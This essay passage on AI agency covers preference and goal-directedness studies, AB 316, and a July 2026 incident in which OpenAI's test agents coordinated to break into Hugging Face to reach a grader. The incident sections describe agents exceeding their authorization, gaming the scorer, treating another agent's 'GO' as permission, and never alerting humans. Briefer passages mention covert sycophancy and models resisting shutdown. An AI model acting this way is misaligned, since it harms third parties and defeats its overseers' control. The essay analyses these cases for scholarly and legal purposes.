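Most of these tests ask what a model would prefer without holding it to the answer. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, instead required 20 models to carry out the task they chose. (This is a different team from the one that found the toxic persona.)

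In one experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. Some tasks were tedious, such as alphabetizing words, and others were creative, such as writing metaphors. Most models were more likely to choose the short version when the task was tedious, even after the researchers controlled for the length of the output. The difference was larger in more capable models.

In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. They avoided questions whose honest answer the user would not want to hear. These questions scored 310 points lower on the scale used for chess ratings, which means the models chose them over otherwise similar questions about 14 percent of the time. The researchers call this covert sycophancy, because a model that avoids the question doesn't have to flatter anyone.

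Nearly every model's favorite questions were those the researchers had written to match what models produce when given free time. The researchers call this preference for "leisure" emergent, meaning that training objectives do not easily explain it. But a model may choose these questions simply because they call for the sort of text it already tends to write, which need not involve enjoying the topic or wanting a rest.

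Like Mazeika and colleagues, Wang and colleagues found that more capable models made fewer circular choices. This differs from the ladder study's result, but the two are compatible. Wang and colleagues tested models that ranged from weak to very strong, whereas the ladder study's clearest comparison of sizes involved three versions of one recent model. A model can also avoid circular choices among a fixed set of tasks and still handle small improvements to an outcome inconsistently.

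A model's choice between two tasks is more informative if the model has to do the one it picks, but it isn't defying anyone by picking a task it was allowed to pick. It would be stronger evidence of an aim if the same preference affected the model's work when it had no choice of task, for example if it quietly did worse on tedious jobs.

### Offering a model what it prefers

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They first had seven models choose between outcomes and fitted a utility scale to each model's answers. The scales correctly predicted 94.4 percent of the choices left out of the fitting, so the models looked as coherent as Mazeika and colleagues would expect.

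Next, the models wrote essays, grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese into English. The prompt described a competition and named something that a sponsor would fund if the model's entry won. One version offered an outcome that this model had ranked highly, and the other offered one it had ranked low. Three language models then judged which entry was better, without seeing what the sponsor had offered. The researchers also tried other changes to the prompt:

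| Change to the prompt | How often judges preferred the resulting work |
|---|---|
| A high-ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| An added plea to do well | 76.8% |
| "World-class" instead of "skilled" in the model's role | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause for the sponsor to fund, instead of no sponsor | 40.5% |

If the change made no difference, the figure would be about 50 percent. Offering models what they supposedly wanted therefore had no detectable effect. The plea improved the work in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task, so the models could do better and the judges could detect the improvement.

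This is a serious problem for anyone who treats the fitted scale as a list of desires in Davidson's sense. Someone who wanted to save lives and believed that a better essay would do so would normally put more effort into the essay. The models had the ranking and were told that better essays would save lives, but the ranking made no difference to their essays.

The models may instead have doubted that the sponsor's offer was real, or tried to do equally good work for every client, as a conscientious translator would. But a translator who already does her best should not improve much when someone asks her to. Harmful causes also made the work worse, so consequences can evidently affect what a model writes, at least when they involve something its makers probably trained it to avoid. The experiment shows that models' choices between outcomes are a poor guide to what motivates them in these tasks,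 but it does not show that they have no aims.

### Building towers from blocks

When a model fails at a task, an ordinary test score doesn't show whether it lacked the skill or had the skill but didn't use it. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, similarly complain that tests of AI agents mix up intelligence and agency. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, found a way to separate a lack of skill from a failure to use it. They define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its resources and abilities to achieve a goal it has been given.

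The tasks took place in a simulated world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimeters high. In the simplest task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of the blocks. It could measure any block any number of times, but every measurement contained a random error, so a careful builder would measure each block several times and use the average.

The researchers also gave the model a smaller task, in which it only had to estimate the height of one block. This showed how well it could measure when it had nothing else to do. They then ran a simulation with the same blocks as in the tower task. The simulation added errors like those the model had made in the smaller task, picked the two blocks that seemed tallest and recorded the true height of the resulting tower. Repeating this 10,000 times gave the average height the model should reach if it measured as carefully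 as it could. Its score was

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

where the random result is what it would get by picking blocks blindly. A score of 1 means that the model used its abilities fully, and 0 means that it did no better than chance.

In an invented example, random towers average 15 centimeters. A skilled model could average 17 but averages 16.5, so its score is (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75. A less skilled model could average only 16 and does, so its score is (16 − 15) / (16 − 15) = 1. The second model builds lower towers, but it is more goal-directed because it does as well as it can.

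Other tasks required more than measuring. In one, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, which meant thinking of possible arrangements, working out their heights and choosing the best. In another, it also had to build the towers while some of its moves went wrong and irrelevant Wikipedia passages appeared in the updates. For both tasks, the researchers tested each skill separately.

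The study tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully, but most models fell clearly short on some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built its towers without doing so.

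Models sometimes do worse as the text they receive grows, which could have explained this shortfall. To check, the researchers had the Gemini models do the smaller tasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better than on the full task, even though the text was at least as long, so length does not explain most of the shortfall.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks. A similar order appeared in a test where a tower of 15 blocks kept falling and the model could rebuild it or give up. This suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly general trait of a model, at least on tasks with blocks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. But encouragement did not bring it close to using its full abilities. The models are old, so the method is more informative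 than their scores.

The method depends on the model understanding how the smaller tasks fit together. If it didn't realize that better measurements would lead to a better tower, it would fail from poor planning, not lack of effort. The transcripts suggest that most models did understand this. Gemini, for example, mentioned measuring again.

A low score also has more than one explanation. Everitt and colleagues point out that makers may have trained a model to keep its answers short or to finish quickly, and the model might stop measuring early to meet that goal instead. Their measure covers only the goal in the prompt. A high score is equally limited evidence of agency. A working thermostat would presumably score 1 at keeping a room warm, because it always uses its full capability.

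### Would it have acted differently?

Kenton and colleagues (2023) proposed defining an agent as a system that would have behaved differently if its actions had affected the world in a different way.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues explain the idea with the example of Mr. Jones, who turns on his sprinkler because water makes his grass green. If his grass needed less water, he would probably water it less, so the effect of watering helps explain why he waters. Their causal diagram distinguishes a change in an outcome, such as a drier lawn today, from a change in the rule that links watering to greenness, such as a new kind of grass. An agent adapts its own rule for acting to the second kind of change, as long as the change comes early enough for the agent to take it into account.

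An installer could test a thermostat by connecting it to an air conditioner instead of a boiler. The switch now cools the room, so when the temperature drops, the thermostat keeps the switch on and makes the room colder. The thermostat alone therefore fails the test. But its designer would have reversed the rule if she had known that the switch would cool the room. She chose the rule for the effects she expected, so she does the adapting, either alone or together with the thermostat.

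A trained model is in between. Suppose an AI agent orders stock on websites where a green button submits the order. Training rewarded completed orders, so the agent learned to press green buttons. If green buttons had canceled orders during training, it would have learned to press something else. To that extent, the model resembles the thermostat, but the training program did the adapting, so no designer had to think about buttons.

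Now suppose that, after release, the model reaches a website where the green button cancels the order. If it keeps pressing green and reporting success, only its training was sensitive to what buttons do. If it notices that the order has disappeared, reads the page and presses another button, the running system has adapted too, without any change to its weights. This is much better evidence that the model is trying to place an order.

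MacDermott and colleagues accept that adaptation comes in degrees and happens at different speeds. A species may grow thicker fur over many generations, while a person who feels cold can put on a coat. They place language models on the highest of Daniel Dennett's four levels of adaptation because models can learn from other people's writing and from instructions in a prompt. That ranking is about how a system can learn, and a sophisticated learner may still have few goals or drop them quickly.

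The causal account also gives a way to identify a goal. If a chatbot changes its political answers to suit each user, it may have the goal of pleasing users. We can then check whether its other decisions also depend on what would please the user. The essay competition was close to such a test, because the researchers varied what winning would bring about. The models did not write better essays when winning would bring about something they ranked highly, so they were apparently not writing to achieve those outcomes.

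By this definition, an AI agent that finds the right button has some agency, even though it is only doing its assigned task. To show that it acts against its makers' intentions, researchers would have to find it adapting its behavior to reach an outcome its makers did not want. Showing that it prefers that outcome in a questionnaire would not be enough.

### Goals that come from someone else

Some philosophers would reply that even the successful buyer is not an agent, because people gave it the goal of placing an order. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) make this one of their main objections in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*. They argue that AI systems work within objectives set in advance and only appear to pursue goals, whereas a bacterium continually adjusts to its surroundings to survive.

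The reply to Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre applies here too. Evolution and upbringing set most human goals, and evolution set the bacterium's, so having goals that came from outside cannot disqualify a system. Formosa and his co-authors can still say that the bacterium has a stake in surviving, as accounts based on self-maintenance do, but then the bacterium differs from the AI system because of that stake, not because of where its goal came from.

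The objection also overstates how exactly makers program goals. Nobody wrote a rule that GPT-4o should rank nationalities or that models should prefer short lists when sorting words. These preferences show that a model can acquire tendencies its makers did not specify, but not that the model chose them.

A better version of the objection concerns autonomy in the strong sense. Formosa and colleagues say that an autonomous agent must have values of its own and be able to examine and revise them. They compare AI systems to people who grow up under severe oppression and take on the values of those who control them. AI systems get their values through training and, on this view, cannot question them.

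The appeal to evolution is weaker here, because evolution has no wishes, whereas a company trains a chatbot to serve the company's purposes. A man hypnotized by a salesman into wanting a car has a weaker claim to that desire as his own than a man who simply likes driving, although neither chose his desire from scratch. Upbringing is a closer comparison, because parents do have intentions. We don't usually think a woman's honesty is less hers because her parents taught it to her. One reason is that she can later ask whether they were right, and keep some of their values and reject others.

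A model's makers also have more power over its preferences than parents have over a child's. Mazeika and colleagues simulated a citizens' assembly and trained a small Llama model to match its choices, which raised agreement on new questions from 73.2 to 90.6 percent. A model that accepts whatever values it is next trained on has not revised its values for reasons of its own. Larger models' answers showed more opposition to having their values changed, but the researchers stress that this is not evidence that present models resist such changes.

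The comparison with oppression therefore supports a narrower conclusion than Formosa and colleagues draw. A woman whose community has taught her to want only to obey may lack full autonomy, but she still acts for reasons when she cooks dinner or hides a letter. Similarly, having a goal set by its makers might make an AI agent less autonomous without preventing it from acting.

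## OpenAI's agents in July 2026: knowing departure from an assigned task

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The break-in took several days, unlike Grok's replies or a model's answers to a questionnaire, and the agents wrote out their reasoning as they went. Many wrote that what they were doing was not part of their task.

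The fullest account of their reasons is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and conduct, investigated with Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart contacted one another, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents in the same tests, so most apparently did neither. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available.

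### What the agents had to do and what they understood

Each agent had an exercise from ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity problems. The agent received a program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to obtain a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof of success. The instructions made clear that an agent would fail if it got the flag without using that flaw.

Many of the exercises were unintentionally impossible, because it is hard to tell whether a particular flaw can be used in an attack. METR estimates that 30 to 40 percent were impossible. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* counts 198 exercises, or 22 percent, that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93 percent of the exercises the agents discussed with one another. The trouble therefore came mainly from agents that probably had no honest way to succeed. They rarely gave up, and those that OpenAI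 allowed to reason for longer were more likely to get involved.

METR looked at samples of 10 to 30 transcripts to see whether the agents knew their conduct was unintended, and found strong evidence that they often did. It found no case where an agent concluded that the attack was part of its exercise. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

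Few agents acted on their doubts. METR describes one that recognized the activity as malicious and declined to take part. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) mentions "some" agents that quit, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical" and wrote, "We won't." Others kept going but limited what they would do. One agent could have deleted or restarted Hugging Face's machines and chose not to, but continued with the rest of the attack. Another asked its peers whether it could email a researcher to request data, and dropped the idea when a leading participant in the attack objected that this would be manipulating a stranger. In about 1,300 transcripts, METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did.

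METR also had an AI system classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Most had more than one:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer (the program that would grade them) or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared resources or login details | 66 |
| To explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
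| Another agent had assigned them the work | 25 |
| To reset the program they had to attack | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main reason for about 60 of them, and finding solutions or other agents' records was the main reason for about 30. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. METR's explanation better fits the fact that many agents were already convinced their exercise had no solution.

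### A false belief about the scorer

Within hours of getting in touch, the agents worked out how to produce the correct flag for any exercise. They could have submitted it and passed. Many instead kept working for days, although OpenAI's actual scoring gave them no reason to.

The agents believed that the scorer would also read the record of their work and fail anyone who had obtained the flag the wrong way. This was reasonable, because the ExploitGym paper describes such a check and their instructions had warned them about using other methods. But OpenAI's own version of the test checked only the flag, so the agents did all this, as OpenAI says, "for no improvement on evaluation score."

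A false belief is useful evidence because it separates what a system takes to be true from what is true. If a woman runs to catch a canceled train, we have to explain her running by her belief that it is about to leave and her desire to be on it, because there is no train. The agents' conduct has the same structure. In Davidson's terms, the belief was that the scorer checked methods, and the desire, if that is the right word, was to pass.

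The belief also explains why the agents called any agent that had seen the correct flag "poisoned". They expected the scorer to look for the point where the flag first appeared, so some warned newcomers not to look at the answer to their own exercise. A system that had only learned to grab answers and hand them in would have submitted the flag.

A thermostat can also respond to something false. If someone puts a hot lamp next to it, it leaves the heating off in a freezing room, and its reading explains this better than the room's temperature does. But the reading only turns the switch on or off. The agents took their belief from a text and combined it with other information, and what it led them to do depended on their situation. Those that had not seen the flag avoided it, those that had seen it looked for a remedy, and some risked failing their own exercise to learn more about the scorer.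 This is close to what functionalists mean by a belief. It will not persuade someone who thinks belief requires consciousness, because the transcripts do not show whether the agents were conscious.

At least one agent also seems to have changed course when its expectations changed. It had hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs the agents had to attack, and it assigned other agents to check. When they found no connection, it appeared to lose interest in the attack. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, such a change is a mark of agency. METR cautions that the agent's transcript ends shortly afterwards, so it may have stopped for another reason.

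### Whether the recorded reasons were the real ones

Much of this evidence comes from the agents' chains of thought, the text that a model writes while it works out what to do. A chain of thought is better evidence than the explanation Grok's account gave after its posts about Hitler, because it comes before the action and becomes part of the input for the next step. Still, an agent could write down a reason that would justify an action but take the action because of something else, just as Larry could want cream soda but go to the barber only for a haircut. For example, an agent might write about the scorer but act from a trained tendency to join in with other agents.

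There are some reasons to trust these records. METR notes that OpenAI tries not to train its models on their chains of thought, so they have less opportunity to learn to write reasoning that merely looks good. The agents also recorded much that reflected badly on them. The argument from false belief does not depend on any single sentence, because the agents kept working after they had the flag.

An experiment would provide better evidence. Researchers could tell half of a group of agents that the scorer checks only the flag, and the rest that it also checks the method. If only the first half submitted the flag and stopped, the belief that the method is checked would be a cause of the longer effort. METR could not test the main model this way because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers.

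The investigation had other limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI, and most of the transcripts were far too long for them to read in full, so they gave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They also had no time to check the classification of reasons carefully, so the numbers in the table are rough.

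OpenAI chose the dates that the investigation covered, agreed on the questions in advance and could remove confidential material. It allowed METR to quote only 30 passages of the agents' reasoning. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. How training had led to this behavior was outside the agreed scope, so what is known about that comes from OpenAI.

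### Four explanations

The agents' behavior looks most like the pursuit of a passing score. They tried one method after another, and the methods had little in common except that each might have led to a pass. This kind of adaptation distinguishes an AI agent that looks for another button from one that keeps pressing the green one. But OpenAI had asked them to pass, so the aim was not their own in the sense people fear. They resemble an accountant who falsifies the books to reach a profit target set by her boss, knowing that he would object.

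Although the exercises were individual, some agents also took on the aim of helping the others, which nobody had asked them to do. One had a large budget left and agreed to end its own run so that the rest could learn from the result. It reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

A second explanation is that training had rewarded this kind of conduct. OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to make a post on a practice website show a particular time, though the site offered no way to set one. The agent got around the site's restrictions, changed the time and earned the reward. Such behavior became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. OpenAI had also trained its models to work together using an official tool. In rare cases they found ways to work together without it, and training reinforced that too.

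Ann Dooms, a professor at the Brussels university VUB, argues that the agents operated within an inadequate scoring system and did not develop malicious intentions. The programmer Simon Willison also suspected early on that training was the main explanation. Commenting on OpenAI's timeline, Willison (2026) pointed out that the trouble had started while the company was training a new model. The attack itself came later, during an evaluation.

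Training can replace the aim as an explanation, rather than just explain where the aim came from, only if it left the agents with habits that account for what they did. A simple habit of cheating does not, because the agents held back an answer that would have passed. OpenAI suggests a more complicated habit, "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how its graders work in order to score well. But a habit of working out what will earn a pass, and then doing what that seems to require, is hard to tell apart from the aim of passing.

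The limits given to OpenAI's agents may have been unclear. In 2025, Palisade Research reported that some models kept working after being told they were about to be shut down. Researchers at Google DeepMind replied that the models were confused about which instructions took priority, not disobedient.

Boland (2025) offers another interpretation, that such tests show early signs of ethical reasoning in AI systems. The agents that refused to attack Hugging Face fit this idea, but most agents that expressed ethical doubts went ahead anyway.

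Whether a system is disobedient or confused depends on what it takes its instructions to be. An employee who uses the company car on weekends is confused if she thinks this is allowed, but disobedient if she knows it isn't. By this test, the agents that wrote that Hugging Face was out of scope were not confused about that limit.

The agents were less clear about who could lift a ban. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent wrote that it should not do unauthorized harm, and it paused. Another agent then sent "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first one continued, writing "GO authorization arrived!" It treated the other agent's permission as if it came from someone with the right to give it. METR adds that agents may have taken one another's requests as instructions because OpenAI had trained them to collaborate. An agent can therefore know that something is forbidden and be confused about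 whether the ban still applies.

OpenAI also found that the model's tendency to break into computer systems during these exercises could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual system prompt and surrounding software. Clearer limits might therefore have prevented much of the harm. The result supports Millière's view that post-training produces tendencies that depend heavily on the prompt. It doesn't show that the July agents had misunderstood their task, since even people who understand a rule follow it better when reminded.

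The remaining explanation is that the agents were imitating human stories. Their messages and reasoning often read like fiction, with exclamations such as "OH MY GOD!" and talk of "permadeath", a word from video games. The role-play objection applies here, since a model can write such lines to suit the scene. Imitation may well explain the tone and some of the self-sacrifice. But it poorly explains why agents avoided a correct answer because of a scoring rule in a technical paper, a detail few stories about hackers would include. Even if the agents were playing a role, their aim would still matter, because an agent that plays a determined cheat for days and adjusts its methods to what it finds is trying to get a pass as part of the role.

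These explanations are mostly compatible. Training probably gave the models the tendency, and impossible exercises and weak limits brought it out. The agents' aim of passing and their false belief about the scorer explain what they did from hour to hour.

### Each run, the model or the group

So far, "the agents" has meant the separate runs, each with its own exercise, budget and record. But the runs shared a model and worked together, so the agent in the philosophical sense might be the individual run, the model or the whole group.

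*Position* (2025) warns that the instability of language models makes it hard to say where one agent built on them ends and another begins. But in July the runs were fairly easy to tell apart. Each kept its own record, and most used a consistent name. When one run discovered that another had the same exercise, it chose a different name to avoid confusion. Runs disagreed with each other, and some refused to do things that others did.

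These disagreements count against treating the model as the agent, as the characters' conflicting wishes did in Smallville. The traits the runs shared, such as persistence and readiness to cooperate, are easier to attribute to the model.

The case for the group is harder to judge. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some groups of people, such as companies and courts, are agents in their own right. Such a group has states that work as beliefs and aims, and it acts on them. It must also keep its views reasonably consistent, which majority voting does not guarantee.

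Suppose three agents vote on whether attacking a company would help them. It would help only if the company has the information they need and they could make use of it:

| | The company has the information | We could use it | The attack would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent B | Yes | No | No |
| Agent C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's answers are inconsistent, even though each agent's answers are consistent. The group could fix this by voting only on the first two questions and drawing the conclusion from the results. It would then hold that the attack would help, even though two of its three members think otherwise. List and Pettit conclude that a group's attitudes are not just a tally of its members' attitudes, which is why they treat the group as an agent in addition to its members.

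The July agents had some of the organization this requires. They divided the work, appointed coordinators, and developed ways to pause or veto a plan. Agents running out of budget handed their research to successors, so projects could outlast the runs that started them. METR thinks that together they reached milestones a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, however long it ran.

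But the agents' coordination often failed. One agent announced a risky step, waited about 40 seconds for a veto, and went ahead when nobody replied. Another complained that others had ignored its requests to pause. Even when pauses and vetoes worked, they mainly kept the agents out of one another's way and did not settle what the group believed. Neighbors who pile up sandbags against a flood can also share a goal and give one another jobs without the group itself becoming an agent.

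The agents' agreement is also weaker evidence of group agency than it would be among people. Of 533 agents already in regular contact before the attack, more than 90 percent soon joined it. Nearly all were copies of one model with similar exercises, so they may have agreed because they reasoned alike, without any collective decision. Small teams within the group may have come closer to List and Pettit's standard. For the July attack as a whole, the individual runs are the best candidates for agents, and "the group decided" is mostly shorthand for what many of them did together.

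### The dispute over "rogue"

Many headlines called the agents "rogue". Critics say the word is inaccurate and shifts blame away from the company. Timaite and Castelle's term "agency washing" reflects the worry about blame. Fortune (2026) calls such language "convenient for the technology companies" because people may hold humans less responsible if they think the agents acted autonomously. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, argues that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's description of the incident as a conspiracy by an AI civilization distracts from human failures at OpenAI.

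OpenAI ran these tests without many of the safeguards it uses for customers. It admits that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running. In late May, one of its teams had noticed agents communicating and using the internet without permission, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp how serious this was.

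Higgins (2026), in *There are no "rogue" AI agents*, goes further and denies that AI can take independent actions. He writes mainly about cases that OpenAI disclosed in September, in which agents got into government databases. He argues that "rogue" implies an independent decision to do something prohibited, whereas the agents' actions were unexpected but not restricted. His description does not fit July, when the instructions ruled out other methods and agents wrote that they had no authorization. The Irish Times' *Humans must always be responsible for AI* (2026) similarly says that AI agents act within parameters that people set. In July, the agents stayed within what OpenAI's systems physically allowed but went beyond what the task permitted.

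*Rogue AI* reports three objections from the neuroscientist Anil Seth to describing the agents in human terms. He says this draws attention away from lax safeguards, leads people to misunderstand why the agents acted, and encourages arguments for AI rights. The first is a fair criticism of much of the coverage. On the second, avoiding human terms makes the agents' actions harder to understand in this case, because it is hard to explain why they kept going without mentioning what they took to be true about the scorer. On the third, saying that the agents had aims does not by itself support AI rights, because having aims does not imply being able to suffer.

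Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* (2026) defines anthropomorphism as attributing human traits such as intent, emotion and desire to something that is not human. But something can have one of these traits without the others, so someone can say the agents were trying to pass without claiming they were excited when they wrote "OH MY GOD!"

Saying that an AI system has aims also need not excuse anyone. If a zookeeper leaves a cage open and a tiger attacks a visitor, the tiger's hunger makes the keeper's mistake worse, because he should have known that tigers get hungry. *Going rogue* calls the incident the clearest warning so far that AI's agency and intelligence are approaching dangerous levels, and such a warning is a reason to demand more of companies. The law can also stop a company from blaming its AI in court, whatever anyone concludes about the AI's aims.

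It is still more accurate to say that the agents knowingly broke the limits of their task to complete it than to call them "rogue", which suggests that they had turned against OpenAI. They were trying to pass the test it had given them. Describing their behavior this way also helps in choosing a remedy. OpenAI now plans to reward agents for reporting that an exercise is broken or for stopping safely, which makes most sense if the July agents continued because they saw no other way to pass.

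## Air Canada's chatbot and California's law on AI defences

Courts have to decide who pays when an AI system causes harm, even though philosophers still disagree about whether such systems act. The best-known ruling came from a dispute with Air Canada over two plane tickets.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, discounts for people travelling because a close relative has died. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot answered that customers who had "already travelled" could apply within 90 days of the date they got their ticket. Moffatt paid full price for a ticket to Toronto and later for one back, and applied for the discount. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow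 applications after a trip. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still would not pay.

Moffatt took the claim to the tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia. Air Canada replied that the correct information was elsewhere on its website. It also argued that it could not be liable for information from any of its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that Air Canada was "in effect" suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions".

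That wording is Rivers's summary of the airline's position. A BBC article later presented it as the airline's own, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis for California's legislature, repeats the mistake. The argument Rivers reports was broader and even weaker, because it would also have excused Air Canada for a human employee's wrong answer on the phone, and companies are routinely held responsible for those.

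Rivers called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just a part of Air Canada's website, and that it made no difference whether wrong information came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed its customers reasonable care, that it carelessly gave out misleading information, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on this and lost money. Rivers found all of this proved and ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees. He found that the airline had been careless in not making sure its chatbot was accurate, so he did not have to ask whether the chatbot itself had been careless or had meant to mislead anyone.

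The chatbot's answer contradicted its makers' published policy, but there is no sign that it had an aim of its own. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked. The chatbot reportedly did not use AI, and Moffatt consulted it almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. If an employee typed the sentence about 90 days into a script, the chatbot followed the script and the employee made the mistake.

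### What AB 316 rules out

Since January 1, 2026, California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) has barred defendants in civil cases who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The law defines AI as a system that varies in its level of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. This definition covers far more than AI agents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) also lists search engines and social media algorithms, so a company could not defend itself by saying that its ranking program chose which posts to spread.

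Defendants can still present evidence that the AI system did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault. The plaintiff still has to prove the rest of the case.

The Assembly committee's analysts thought the ordinary rules could be hard to apply to learning systems. A company is negligent if it creates an unreasonable risk of foreseeable harm, but a system trained on data may do things that neither its developer nor its user expected. The analysts cited a program that Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, trained to play a boat-racing game. The program learned to circle a harbor, hitting other boats and catching fire, because this scored more points than finishing the race. The analysts also worried about claims such as fraud, which require intent, because it is hard to say whose intent counts when an AI system produced the false statement.

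However, the same analysts wrote that nobody seemed to have tried the defense in California and that it would probably fail. The Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no case in which it had worked. The law was a precaution, because its sponsors did not want to wait through decades of lawsuits to find out whether courts would accept the defense.

The bill removed one argument and did not change the grounds for liability, so TechNet, an industry group, misread it when it objected that companies would be strictly liable, or liable even if they had done nothing wrong. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce made a better objection, that courts might also exclude evidence about whether a company could have foreseen the harm. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025), amendments on September 2, 2025, made clear that other defenses remain.

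The Assembly committee had expected the bill to stop companies from arguing that an AI system acted unforeseeably. Under the final text, a company cannot argue that the AI acted by itself, but it can argue that no careful company would have expected the AI to act as it did. The amendments were fair to defendants, but courts will find it difficult to separate the two arguments, because a good lawyer will try to present the first as the second.

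### A piano in storage

Suppose Ana Ortiz keeps a $4,000 piano in unit 14, which she rents from a storage company in Fresno. The company uses an AI agent to clear the units of customers who have stopped paying, and has told it to free 20 units by Friday. The agent finds only 19 unpaid units, so it adds Ortiz's, although she has paid. It books a disposal firm, which takes the piano to the dump. Ortiz sues the storage company for negligence.

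AB 316 applies because the AI agent works out from customer records which bookings to make, and the company "used" it. Ortiz could also sue the developer of the model or the firm that adapted it for storage companies. She has to prove that the storage company did not take reasonable care, for example because it let the agent order disposals that nobody checked, and that she lost her piano as a result. The company might answer in several ways:

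| The company's answer | Under AB 316 |
|---|---|
| Nobody told the AI agent to clear unit 14. It did that by itself. | Barred |
| A leak had already ruined the piano. | Allowed, as evidence about causation |
| The agent had handled 3,000 disposals without touching a paid unit, so we had no reason to expect this. | Allowed, as evidence about foreseeability |
| Our software supplier had switched off the payment check without telling us. | Allowed, as evidence of another company's fault |
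| Ortiz ignored two notices that her unit was on the list. | Allowed, as evidence of her own fault |

If a jury found Ortiz 10 percent at fault for ignoring the notices, she would get $3,600. The jury presumably could not assign a share of the fault to the AI agent, because that would allow the defence that California's law bars.

Suppose the agent's record includes the line "Unit 14 is paid up, but I need one more." This would be good evidence that the agent knowingly broke a limit, much as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. It would not help the company, because it only adds detail to the excuse that the law forbids. It might help Ortiz, since it suggests that the company set a target that encouraged cheating and had nobody monitoring the agent. But she could also win if the agent had confused unit 14 with unit 41, because the company is responsible for what happened to the piano in either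 case.

### The first lawsuits

As of late November 2026, no reported court decision appears to have applied AB 316. An early test may come from a lawsuit that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, filed against OpenAI on September 29 over the break-in at Hugging Face. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the complaint cites the law to preempt the argument that the agents, not the company, did the hacking. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

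Even with AB 316, the nonprofit still has to show that someone knew, because it accuses OpenAI of breaking a state law against "knowingly" accessing computers without permission. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that the complaint alleges both that the agents knew they had no permission and that people at OpenAI caused the access with "actual knowledge or in willful blindness". The agents' written reasoning is strong evidence for the first claim, but much weaker evidence of what OpenAI's employees knew.

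A court could avoid deciding what the agents knew by relying entirely on what the employees knew. If it instead treated the agents' knowledge as the company's, it would have to decide what it means for an AI system to know something, at least for legal purposes. Federal law raises a similar problem. The Indian Express' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* reports that the main federal computer crime statute requires intent, and that no court has decided how to determine intent when a program breaks in without human direction.

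Daniel Gervais and John Nay have proposed a way to do this, which Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own* summarizes. They point out that courts already infer intent from what people do and attribute it to companies, which have no minds. They suggest that a court consider five things:

- how far the system went beyond what a person told it to do
- whether it kept pursuing a goal past obstacles
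- whether its makers designed it to win people's trust
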